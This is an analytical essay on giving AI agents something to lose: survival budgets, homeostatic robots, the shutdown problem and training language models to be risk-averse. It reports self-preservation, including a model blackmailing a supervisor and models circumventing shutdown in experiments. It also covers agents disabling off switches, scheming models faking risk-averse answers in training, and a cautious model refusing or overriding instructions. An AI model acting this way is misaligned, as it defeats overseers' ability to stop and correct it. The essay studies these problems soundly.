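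The same paper also shows that an agent can succeed if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn, and if advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. A doctor who knows how to treat a 3-millimetre spot on an X-ray can usually treat a 3.1-millimetre spot the same way. The agent learns to predict the mentor's choice, and acts on its prediction if the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor. As the planned number of steps grows, the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero, and so does the amount by which its risk of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's.

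The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Its agent and mentor start from the same state and then act separately, so if the agent ruins its chances of later reward, that loss counts against it even if it then acts as well as it can. The agent's average reward per step still approaches the mentor's.

The number of questions an agent asks depends heavily on how many features are needed to describe a situation. If we leave out the constants in the formula for the 2025 method, an agent that runs for a million steps asks on about 10% of them when there are two features and about 53% when there are ten. Real situations usually have many more than ten features, although fewer may matter.

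### What if nobody is there to ask?

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent with no mentor. In each round it can abstain, which always earns 0, or commit to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work in one familiar situation, and its reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar.

They proved two negative results. If extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms do this because they begin by trying every option once. If every situation is far from the familiar one, the agent has no safe way to find out whether committing would help, so it can do no better than to keep abstaining, even though it may be missing a benefit in every round.

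Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut give the agent a trusted region around the familiar situation. The agent always abstains outside this region. It divides the region into small boxes and commits in each one until it has good evidence that committing there does harm. The agent's average loss, compared with always making the right choice, approaches zero as long as the mix of situations stays the same.

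The radius of the trusted region is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds the agent will run, so it is about 6.9 for 1,000 rounds and 13.8 for a million. An agent with more rounds ahead of it has more time to make up for a bad loss, so it can explore further out. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that, in their model, any particular error stops counting as a catastrophe if the agent runs for long enough. But a fatal crash is just as bad if the car was going to make a million more trips. Their agent avoids losses too large to recover from, but it doesn't treat any loss as permanent.

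### Where do these agents settle?

An agent that must always be able to return can go as far as the last point from which return is possible, much as a shielded agent can go to the edge of the states where the shield can keep it safe. If the best rewards are at that point, the agent will go there. An agent that is instead penalized for losing options will go past that point if the reward outweighs the penalty.

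With the other methods, the agent stops at the edge of what is familiar, wherever the danger is. Suppose that in the margin illustration the mentors have always stayed at least 3 units from the safety boundary. Going closer would be a simple event with no precedent, so a Golden Handcuffs agent with a large enough L would stay at least 3 units away. In the earlier calculations, doubling the reward for going close to the boundary moved the agent nearer to it. Here it would not, as long as rewards stayed between 0 and 1, because a gain of at most 1 cannot make up for the risk of −L. The agent therefore passes the third test if the method's assumptions hold.

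It also does better than any of the earlier methods on the second test, about hazards nobody listed. The agent avoids going closer than 3 units, so the designer does not have to imagine what might go wrong there, but the agent would avoid a harmless shortcut there just as firmly.

The margin of 3 units comes entirely from the mentors. If they had always flown at half a unit, the agent could fly there too. The protection also weakens each time a mentor sets a new precedent. The safety result limits how soon the agent can copy an event after its first occurrence, and the limit depends on L and on the length of the program needed to recognize the event. In an invented example where L is 1,000 times the size needed to rule out a first occurrence, the event has to happen at least 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it. After that, the guarantee no longer applies, and the agent may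 cause the event whenever that would increase its reward.

Rasmussen's mechanics and schedulers would make poor mentors for this reason. Someone who skips a check on one busy shift in ten may still be fairly safe, because they do the check on the other nine. An agent that has watched enough of those busy shifts could skip it every time.

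## What happens when the agent's own survival is at stake?

The most literal way to give an agent a pilot's stakes is to let an accident end the agent. Designers already do this when they end an episode at a crash. Agents in real use can also come to an end gradually, as when a trading program loses its capital or a customer loses patience with a chatbot.

*Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents of this kind. Each agent has a survival budget, which goes up with every reward and down with every loss. If the budget reaches zero, the agent stops for good. Unlike a safety budget, which limits the harm an agent may cause, a survival budget is what the agent needs to keep earning.

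The budget cannot fall below zero, so the agent never pays more than it has. If it has 10 left and causes a loss of 100, it pays 10, and the person it works for may have to bear the other 90. The value of an action to the agent is therefore

expected reward, with losses capped at the budget + expected future reward, counting only cases where the agent survives

A cap on the agent's losses makes it reckless, because it ignores any loss beyond the cap. But expecting future reward makes the agent cautious, because it would lose all of that reward if it stopped operating.

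### The assistant with one round left

In the main example, an AI assistant answers a person's questions. The budget is the person's accumulated satisfaction, and the person ends the conversation if it reaches zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one.

| Choice | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward with a budget of 10 |
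|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the person. But if the assistant has a budget of 10 and one round left, losses of 20 and 100 both count as 10. The extreme answer is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, and the assistant chooses it. The assistant has no built-in preference for risk, but capping its losses makes the risky answer the one with the highest average reward.

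The assistant loses more by ending a longer conversation. Asking for detail never ends the conversation, while the extreme answer ends it 5% of the time. With a budget of 10, the extreme answer earns 8 more than asking in the current round. If it goes well, it also adds 10 to the budget instead of 1, which saves the assistant nine rounds of asking before it can survive a bad moderate answer. Each of those rounds would earn 6 less than a moderate answer, or 54 in total. Ignoring the risk to the rest of the conversation, the extreme answer is therefore about 62 better. The 5% risk outweighs this only if the rest of the conversation is worth more than about 1,240, or nearly 180 rounds at 7 each. This rough estimate fits the results of Jarne Ornia and colleagues, whose assistant stops choosing the extreme answer at a conversation length somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds.

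They also prove that an agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. With ten rounds left and a worst possible loss of 100 per round, a budget above 1,000 is enough, because even ten of the worst losses could not use it up. So the survival stake matters mainly when the budget is small. It then makes the agent cautious if many rounds are left and reckless if few are.

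The margin illustration shows the same pattern. Suppose the agent earns 10 per step, minus 1 for each unit of margin, and a crash has no penalty beyond ending the run. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that could run indefinitely keeps a margin of about 2.5 units from the safety boundary. With two steps left it keeps about 0.3 units, and on its last step it keeps none. A pilot on the last flight before retirement still has reason to be careful because a crash could be fatal, but this agent loses only the reward it would have earned in its remaining steps.

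### Two coins and five language models

In a simpler experiment, the agent chooses between two coins each round. One always pays 1, while the other wins or loses 10 with equal probability and so averages zero. An agent that had to pay all its losses would never flip the second coin. But if the agent can lose only what it has, and it starts with a budget of 1 and has three rounds, flipping the risky coin first gives an expected final budget of about 6.9, compared with 6.5 for taking the safe coin first. With ten rounds, the safe coin is the better first choice.

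Jarne Ornia and colleagues put this puzzle to five language models. With ten rounds, all five chose the safe coin. With three rounds, the models that reason at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the risky coin when the prompt gave them time to think. They chose the safe coin when the prompt told them to answer quickly, and so did the two models that don't reason this way, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

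The researchers present these answers as an illustration, not as statistical evidence. The prompt told the models to maximize expected returns, so the answers show which models could work out the consequences of the rules. They don't measure aversion to going broke. Correct answers did not always come from correct reasoning. In the ten-round game, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro counted the full loss of 10 in the last round even for a player with less than 10. Still, the results suggest that better reasoning can make an agent more reckless, because an agent has to notice the cap before exploiting it.

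### Why a bigger penalty does not help

Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied person from 100 to 10,000 would not fix the assistant. With a budget of 10, it would still count the loss as 10 and choose the extreme answer.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues propose rewarding the alternative instead. This is sure to work if some other action shares no possible outcomes with the harmful one. Asking for detail always leaves the person neutral, and the extreme answer never does, so the designer can raise the reward for leaving the person neutral from 1 to more than 9. Raising the reward for satisfying the person would not work, because the extreme answer does that slightly more often than the moderate one. The extra reward should apply only when the budget is low. Otherwise the assistant might keep asking for detail forever, because each request would earn more than the 7 it expects from a moderate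 answer.

If the designer controls the training score, a more direct fix is to add a catastrophe penalty for the full loss at the step where the agent stops.

The other proposed remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more future reward to protect. This takes more computation and gives the agent a stronger reason to keep itself running.

### Machines that can be harmed

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argued that an intelligent machine should have self-preservation as a goal. Living things survive through homeostasis, keeping internal conditions such as temperature within a range compatible with life. Man and Damasio proposed robots that regulate themselves in a similar way, with soft bodies and sensors that could detect a cut in the skin.

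Their argument bears on the second of the four tests, which concerns hazards nobody listed. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected that a robot concerned with its own survival "might creatively solve the challenges that it encounters", so designers would not have to program a response to every danger. Anything that damages the robot would matter to it, even if no designer had thought of it. They had proposed such a robot but had not built one.

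The mathematics came earlier. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward as the satisfaction of a bodily need, and proved that an agent seeking such rewards is also keeping its body stable. The agent has a drive, D, which measures how far its internal state is from the ideal, and

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

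where β is a constant. Suppose β is 100, the ideal energy level is 0, and the drive is the square of the distance from it. A fall from 0 to −0.1 then costs the agent 1, while a fall from −0.5 to −0.6 costs 11. This does well on the first test, whether resistance grows before the limit, at least for limits on the agent's own condition.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, built a neural network with a vulnerability of this sort. It classified pictures of the digits 0 to 9, and the digits it accepted changed its learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each example. Accepting a digit from 5 to 9 raised the rate, and accepting a digit from 0 to 4 lowered it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 pictures, the network used recent examples to test whether it would classify better with the changed rate, and accepted or rejected the digit accordingly.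 If it misread a digit, it could change the rate in the wrong direction and become worse at reading digits.

The researchers then kept swapping the labels, so pictures of zeros might suddenly be labeled as nines. When the labels never changed, the vulnerable network was slightly less accurate than one with a constant learning rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the constant-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the vulnerable network kept improving. A network whose learning rate varied at random did badly, so changing the rate was not enough by itself.

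This experiment measured adaptability, not caution, because the network had no safety boundary to approach. It also does not show that the vulnerability caused the improvement. Of the three networks, only the vulnerable one could test a new learning rate before adopting it. An ordinary network with the same ability might have done as well without any risk. The experiment also included no comparison with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, such as Adam.

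### Does a vulnerable machine protect anyone else?

A pilot's fear of crashing protects the passengers only because they are on the same aircraft. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) tested whether a machine's concern for its own condition would extend to a companion. Two simulated agents each had high or low energy, and an agent with high energy had a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. Only one had food, which it could eat or pass to its partner. The episode ended if either agent stayed at low energy for ten steps in a row.

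An agent that regulated only its own energy hardly ever shared food, and letting it observe its partner's energy made little difference. It shared when the researchers added half of the partner's drive to its own, so that the partner's hunger counted partly as its own. An agent with this link that could also observe its partner's energy learned to pass food mainly when the partner needed it.

The selfish agent let its partner starve even though that ended its own episode too. One likely reason is that the agent earns reward only by getting closer to its ideal state, so a well-fed agent has little reward left to gain and loses almost nothing when the episode ends. Regulating its own body and having future reward to protect are therefore different stakes, although both can look like self-preservation.

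Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argued that AI must be both vulnerable and empathic if people want to avoid sociopathic robots. The food experiment supports the claim that vulnerability is not enough, but it doesn't show that vulnerability is necessary, because Yoshida and Man did not test an agent that had no needs of its own and cared only about its partner's energy.

A vulnerable machine may not become more careful when it is in trouble. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes two ways an agent can respond as its internal condition worsens, and the designer has to choose between them. The agent can stick more closely to actions it already knows, or it can act more randomly in search of a way out.

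### A reason to avoid the off switch

An agent that gets no more reward once it stops running has a reason to keep anything from stopping it, including its overseers. Suppose an agent expects 100 more reward if it keeps running and none if someone shuts it down. The chance of a shutdown is 50%, but the agent could reduce it to 10% by interfering. Its expected reward is 50 if it doesn't interfere and 90 if it does, so it would give up as much as 40 in reward to interfere.

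The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a general version of this in *The Shutdown Problem*. He considered agents that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers the results of running to those of shutdown reliably tries to prevent the button from being pressed, and one that prefers the results of shutdown tries to get it pressed. The motor controller whose rewards were all negative is an example of the second kind.

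In Jarne Ornia's model, the designer faces a dilemma because the future reward that makes the agent careful about accidents also makes it unwilling to be stopped. The assistant gave up its extreme answer only when the rest of the conversation was worth about 1,240. At that value, lowering the chance of a shutdown from 50% to 10% would be worth nearly 500. An assistant with one round left would have very little reason to resist a shutdown, but it would give the extreme answer.

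Some proposals would strengthen that reason. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes agents under pressure to preserve and expand their future options, and a shutdown removes all of those options. In the earlier grid experiment, agents disabled their off switch when the penalty counted only lost options.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that arguments of this kind establish a catastrophic risk. Even if survival helps an agent achieve one goal, the agent may not pursue survival overall, because it may also care about people's wishes or welfare. A catastrophe would also set back most goals, so an agent might prefer to be shut down before causing one. These are good objections to the claim that almost any capable agent will protect itself. They are weaker against a survival stake, because the designer has deliberately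 made being shut down a loss for the agent. To accept shutdown, the agent would need another goal strong enough to outweigh that loss.

### Do language models already resist shutdown?

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, language models have acted to avoid shutdown, although nobody had given them an explicit survival budget. In one test, Anthropic's Claude 4 read invented emails saying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Thorstad recounts that the model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

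Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, described in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. The models were solving a series of maths problems when they learned that a shutdown would interrupt them. Without an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 got around it in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over every other one, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of trials.

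Researchers disagree about why the models resist shutdown. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same kind of test and traced the resistance to a misguided attempt to finish what the model took to be its main task. The resistance vanished when the prompt clearly gave priority to allowing the shutdown. According to Thorstad, it also disappeared when the researchers told the models they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. If a strong drive to survive had caused the resistance, that news should have increased it.

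These results are strong evidence against the models in this test having feared for their existence. They are weaker evidence that a model has no reason to keep itself running, since a clear instruction might outweigh such a reason. The cause also matters less to an overseer than the behaviour, because a machine that blocks its off switch to finish some maths is still running when someone wanted it to stop.

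Thorstad adds that Schlatter and colleagues studied a single task in which no serious harm was possible, and that one model accounted for most of the resistance. The tested models are from 2025, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. But the experiment shows that an unfinished task can be enough to make a system resist shutdown, and a designer who adds a survival stake would give it a second reason to do so.

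### Can an accident count against the agent when a shutdown does not?

Man and Damasio anticipated the danger of self-protecting robots and, as Science News reports, proposed two rules in response, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". The food-sharing experiment shows that linking an agent to another's condition can lead it to help. But the partner's drive counted only half as much as the agent's own, so when both were hungry, eating reduced the total drive twice as much as sharing. Even a robot that put people first might resist a shutdown if it believed, rightly or wrongly, that they were better off with it running.

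Thorstad suggests looking at preferences that change in response to a request. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. An agent could likewise prefer to continue its task until an overseer asks it to stop, and then prefer to stop. But he warns that technical solutions to the shutdown problem can considerably reduce a model's performance.

A more direct reply is to treat crashes and shutdowns differently. The agent would lose its future reward if it crashed, but if its overseers shut it down, it would receive a credit equal to the reward it would otherwise have earned. In the example with 100 at stake, it would expect 100 whether or not it interfered with the switch, so it would gain nothing by interfering.

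The credit has to match the agent's prospects closely. With a fixed credit of 80, an agent that expects 100 still gains by preventing a shutdown, while one that expects 50 gains by causing it. The incentive to cause a shutdown may be useful if the agent expects little because it is about to cause a disaster, and Thorstad does not count it as a fault in that case. But a fixed credit also protects the agent from the results of its recklessness. If an overseer stops the aircraft just before it hits a building, the agent receives 80, even though its own flying had left it expecting almost nothing.

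The designer also has to distinguish accidents from shutdowns. One way is to list the accidents that take away the agent's future, but then the agent has no stake in avoiding an accident that is not on the list. The other is to make every stop a loss for the agent, except for certain authorized kinds of shutdown. This still protects against unlisted accidents, but it gives the agent a reason to prevent any form of shutdown the designer forgot to authorize, such as someone unplugging it.

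## Can language models be trained to act as if they had something to lose?

A designer who does not want an agent to try to preserve itself could give it something else to lose, such as money. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill work out how this might apply to language models. They worry about misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend, such as making paperclips. If such a model pursued its goal openly, its developers would modify it or shut it down, so it has little to lose by trying to escape their control.

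Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying such a model for its work and, after some safety checks, letting it spend the money as it likes. If it rebels and fails, it forfeits the pay. But this is far too expensive if the model values every extra dollar equally. If it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it the whole universe, its developers would have to offer more than half the universe to make cooperation the better choice.

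They therefore propose training models to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, so that a model values each extra unit less than the last. Such a model would choose a likely modest payment over an unlikely enormous gain, whatever its goals. Developers would still try to give the model good goals, with risk aversion as a backup in case that failed.

### How much would a model have to be paid?

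The proposal recommends constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), which comes from exponential utility. If w is the model's wealth in dollars, its utility is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. With α at 0.01, a coin flip for $100 or nothing has a utility of 0.5 × (1 − exp(−1)), or 0.316. A sure $38 has the same utility, so the model takes the coin flip over a sure $37 and refuses it for a sure $39. A risk-neutral model would hold out for $50.

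The model's utility can never exceed 1, so a 50% chance of winning the universe is worth at most 0.5. If the model assigns only a 51% chance to its developers paying what they promised, an offer of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. If the model discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

The same formula gives the highest chance of a successful rebellion at which the model still cooperates.

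| Offer | If the model is 51% sure of being paid | If it is 99% sure |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 32% | 63% |
| $394 | 50% | 97% |
| $4,000 | 51% | 99% |

A larger payment moves this threshold at first, but above a few hundred dollars it has almost no effect, and only more trust will move the threshold further. Thornley and MacAskill therefore strongly emphasize keeping promises to models, in training as well as in use, and building a public record of kept promises.

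The proposal's main condition, also shown in the table, is that the model must think it is more likely to be paid than to rebel successfully. A model that is 99% sure of its pay and 99.5% sure of victory will rebel however much it is offered. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but they expect weaker models to come first. Those models would have reason to doubt their chances, because an apparent opportunity to escape might be a test or someone might be watching. Developers could pay them to reveal their real goals or do safety research before the stronger models arrive.

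### Why this kind of risk aversion?

Many utility functions make an agent risk-averse, but most make it more willing to take risks as it gets richer. An agent with logarithmic utility, a common choice in economics, values the coin flip for $100 at about $23 if it owns $10, and at almost $50 if it owns a million. An agent with CARA and α at 0.01 values the flip at $38 in both cases, so paying the agent doesn't make it more willing to gamble.

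This also makes training easier, because a trainer can mark a choice as right or wrong without knowing what the model already owns, what it expects to earn, or whether it counts money paid to other copies of itself as its own. According to Thornley and MacAskill, only CARA and risk-neutral agents are unaffected by such background risks.

Repeating a bet doesn't change a CARA agent's choice either. People who refuse a single favourable bet often accept a hundred of them, because the wins and losses tend to even out. But a CARA agent that prefers $39 to one coin flip also prefers $3,900 to 100 independent flips, because it values the flips at $3,800, although they would pay $5,000 on average. This matters for a language model because thousands of copies may face the same choice at once.

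An outsider would find it hard to outbid the developers. If the model thinks it has a 51% chance of getting $394 from its developers and a 50% chance of being paid by somebody else, it stays with its developers however much the outsider offers. This meets the third of the four tests, on trading safety for reward, at least for an agent that really has these preferences.

Too much risk aversion can lead a model to steal. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. If the risk-aversion parameter α is 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09, so the model cooperates. If α is 0.1, the values are 0.51 and 0.63, so it steals. A much lower α can also work if the payment is larger. With α at 0.000001, a payment of about $3.94 million would be enough, or roughly $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think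 a very capable system could easily earn back.

### Can a model learn this from small gambles?

Nobody can safely train a model on real opportunities to take over the world, so developers would have to train it on small gambles and hope that its risk aversion carries over to enormous ones. Small gambles give the model little to learn from, because risk aversion barely changes their value. With α at 0.01, a coin flip for $10 is worth $4.88 instead of $5, and the preference becomes obvious only with larger prizes.

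Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested how far a model's risk aversion generalizes beyond the stakes it was trained on. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on gambles with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In the largest gambles, a safe option offered a better chance of a smaller gain, while a risky option offered a lower chance of a vast one. The researchers labelled the safe option "Cooperate", but the model saw only the amounts and probabilities.

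Before training, the model chose the safe option about 2% of the time. The researchers tried several methods:

- With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, the rate rose to about 70%.
- Tie training, which adds questions where the best options are exactly equal in value, also reached about 70%.
- Direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%.
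- Activation steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it answers, reached 39%.

The researchers found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen3 and in Gemma and Llama models. They also trained a reward model, which scores answers instead of writing them. It ranked risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but recognising a good answer is easier than producing one.

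A rise from 2% to 70% is large for such a simple method, but the model still picks the risky option about 3 times in 10. Over ten independent choices of this kind, it would choose safely every time in only about 3% of cases (0.7¹⁰). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the preference is not yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe.

### Training a character instead of answers

A model trained on worked gambles may learn to answer questions about gambles without acquiring a general attitude to risk. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train the attitude directly. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a character, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". Each description also gave the CARA formula, with α set to 0.01.

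The model then answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions, such as whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one. A frozen copy of the model, with the description in its prompt, assigned a probability to each word of those answers. Training moved the first model's probabilities toward the copy's, until it answered more as if the description were in its own prompt. The test used a menu of options with exact probabilities, and none of the training questions had that format.

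Dhoot and colleagues trained four models on each of twelve versions of the description, and compared them with models trained directly on low-stakes gambles using Zhang and colleagues' methods. They also varied the test format by having the model make the decision as part of a longer task, act through a software tool, read probabilities given in words such as "likely", or divide a budget freely. The table gives the share of choices that matched CARA, for the description that worked best on the original test.

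| Model | Original test, before training | Original test, after character training | Changed formats, best direct training | Changed formats, character training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 57% | 90% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 50% | 95% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 85% | 77% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 83% | 75% |

The two Qwen models did far better on the changed formats with character training than with any kind of direct training, which scored between 46% and 57%. The budget task shows part of the reason. Qwen models trained by imitating worked answers typically replied in a few tokens and put the whole budget into the gamble, while the character-trained ones usually wrote out a long calculation and kept most of the money back.

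But the same two Qwen models improved much less on the original test, where they chose the safe option 54% and 39% of the time. With the description in the prompt, they had chosen it about 85% of the time, so training had passed on only part of the character. The Gemma models, by contrast, learned the character well on the original test, but direct training beat character training on the changed formats. A developer could not assume from these results that either method would work on another model.

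Gemma-4-31B seems to have learned to take the safe option without working out what the gamble was worth. Most of the tests could not detect this, because the safe option was usually the right answer, and the model made the right choice every time in three of the four changed formats. On the budget task, it put nothing into the gamble, although the right share was at least 8% and as high as 69%. A further test offered gambles that a CARA agent should only just accept, and the model refused all 64.

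The wording of the description also mattered. On all four models, telling the model what kind of agent it is worked better than telling it what to do in a given situation. Including worked examples usually made the results worse.

### What else changed?

Dhoot and colleagues also asked the models about other attitudes and found one large, consistent side effect. All four models became more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Averaged over the twelve descriptions, the rate rose from 7% to 26% in Gemma-4-31B and from 33% to 72% in Qwen3.8-27B.

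As a control, the researchers trained each model on an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection. This training alone raised Qwen3.8-27B's preference for early reward to 53%, but had no such effect on Gemma-4-31B. So part of the change in the Qwen model may come from the training method, while the change in the Gemma model probably comes from the description of risk aversion.

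The proposal could work less well if models are impatient, because some of the payments would have to come late. Developers cannot easily tell good safety research from bad when a model produces it, so Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying once somebody can judge it. If that takes five years and the model discounts at 10% a year, the required payment rises from $394 to $633. For a more impatient model, the payment would have to be larger still, or distant payments would have no effect.

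The researchers found little change in general knowledge or reasoning. Attitudes to power changed only slightly, and attitudes to survival moved in different directions in different models.

### A choice on paper is not conduct near a hazard

These experiments involved no real money. The model was asked to imagine that it had a bank account and had to choose between prizes. The largest sums were so far beyond the world economy that the prompt had to include an explanation of how to think of them as resources. A model can answer such questions correctly by applying a formula, even if it has no tendency to be cautious with a real account.

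Survey answers about day-care fines did not match what parents did in the field study, and language models might likewise act differently from how they say they would. Asking the model to act through a tool comes closest to testing what it does. Most of the character-trained models did very well on this test, but the tool was still part of an imaginary situation.

A model can learn to be careful with its own resources without becoming more careful with people's lives. With its best description, Gemma-4-31B made the risk-averse choice 81% of the time when the prize was computing time. When the choice concerned the number of lives saved, it did so 15% of the time, the same as before training. This may be what Dhoot and colleagues asked for, since the description limited the caution to the model's own resources.

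The proposal is aimed at a model that deliberately weighs rebellion against pay, and it does little about accidents. If a coding agent misreads an instruction and is about to delete a customer's database, an aversion to losing money would restrain it only if it suspected that the deletion might be a mistake and expected to lose money for it. On the second test, which concerns hazards nobody listed, payment has the same weakness as a pilot's stakes, because neither helps when the agent doesn't suspect the hazard.

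Thornley is also an author of both experimental papers, though they report failures prominently. No independent group has yet tested the idea on the largest models, and the models in these two studies have at most 31 billion parameters.

### Would the caution spread, or fail to take hold?

In public discussion of the proposal, one critic worried that a scheming model, which hides its real goals, might become too cautious to do anything unusual, including accepting a deal. Such a model would gain nothing from a payment if asking for it meant admitting to bad goals. Thornley replied that it should be easy to get a risk-averse schemer to reveal itself by promising it $1,000 with few conditions. That is true for an ideal CARA agent that trusts the offer. But Gemma-4-31B refused all 64 of the gambles that a CARA agent should only just accept, which suggests that a trained model could be more cautious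 than the CARA formula prescribes.

This caution could also make models less useful. Thornley and MacAskill answer that the model would be averse to risk only with its own resources. Hedge fund traders are careful with their own savings, but their bosses use bonuses to get them to take risks with the fund's money. Developers could design a model's pay in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that caution spreads between domains in language models. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty also made them more averse to risk in economic decisions. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score was associated with a fall of 2% to 8% in its appetite for risk. The effect persisted when prompts pushed against it, and it changed the models' economic forecasts. Because the study shows ethical training affecting economic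 decisions, it doesn't prove that training models to be cautious about money would make them cautious elsewhere, but it suggests that developers can't count on confining a model's attitude to risk to one domain.

Critics also doubted that the preference would take hold in a scheming model, which could recognise the training and choose the risk-averse answers until its developers released it. Thornley and MacAskill concede that a model which is already ambitious and scheming would probably try this, so they hope to train in the risk aversion earlier. The utility function is simple, and they cite an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The training also doesn't have to give the model a particular goal, because even a model that wants paperclips is acceptable if it is risk-averse about getting them. In the discussion, Thornley said he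 was not confident that the preference would survive in a badly misaligned model, only that the chance was good enough to justify larger experiments, and the results so far support no stronger claim.

Another objection is that a risk-averse model might wait to attempt a takeover until it was strong enough to win. A risk-neutral model might try while it was still likely to fail, and the failed attempt would alert everyone to the danger. Thornley answered that an attempt clear enough to alarm people would also have a worrying chance of success, and that developers could use the waiting period to buy honest information and useful research. The critic agreed that risk-averse models would probably be preferable, but thought evidence from a deal would persuade far fewer people than a failed takeover.

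### When a cautious model fears the wrong thing

An agent that strongly dislikes bad outcomes may take drastic steps to prevent them, including outcomes its developers didn't have in mind. Thornley and MacAskill imagine a model that cares only about human welfare and is told to do something that would almost certainly do great good but would slightly raise the risk of a terrible future. The model might refuse, or do something far worse to rule out that future.

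Payment helps here if the model could spend the money on making the catastrophe less bad. Suppose an instruction multiplies the risk of catastrophe by k, and the model expects to receive and spend its pay in a share q of the catastrophes. If it cares mainly about unmitigated catastrophes, obeying multiplies their risk by k × (1 − q). It will obey if this is less than 1, which means k must be below 1/(1 − q). If q is 50%, it accepts anything less than a doubling of the overall risk, and if q is 90%, anything less than a tenfold increase.

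When the original risk is tiny, though, an ordinary instruction might multiply it a thousandfold. The model would then obey only if it was more than 99.9% sure that it could still collect and use its pay during a catastrophe, and it is unlikely to be that sure. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge they have not fully solved this problem, and they advise developers not to combine CARA with the goal of maximizing welfare. They think CARA better suits a model whose main aim is to follow instructions within set limits, because such a model would regard serious disobedience as the catastrophe.

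### Training working models to avoid harm

Most developers train their language models directly against harmful behaviour, adapting methods used on robots, rather than paying the models or trying to shape their attitude to money. Dai and colleagues published an early example of this direct training, Safe RLHF, in 2023. It builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to write the kind they prefer.

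In Safe RLHF, people compare answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns to predict the harm comparisons, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for harmless ones. Training then maximizes the expected reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the expected cost within a limit. As with a robot's safety budget, only the average has to stay within the limit. The robot's costs were never negative, so a limit of zero ruled out all harm. In Safe RLHF, a limit of zero still allows a harmful answer with a cost of 18 if nine harmless answers have a cost of −2 each.

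One remedy is to give more weight to the worst cases. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applied this to preference training and tested models on prompts that tend to draw out bad answers. On the prompts with the lowest scores, its model received a higher average reward than models trained in the ordinary way. Like CVaR in other agents, this method depends on a score that is low in the bad cases.

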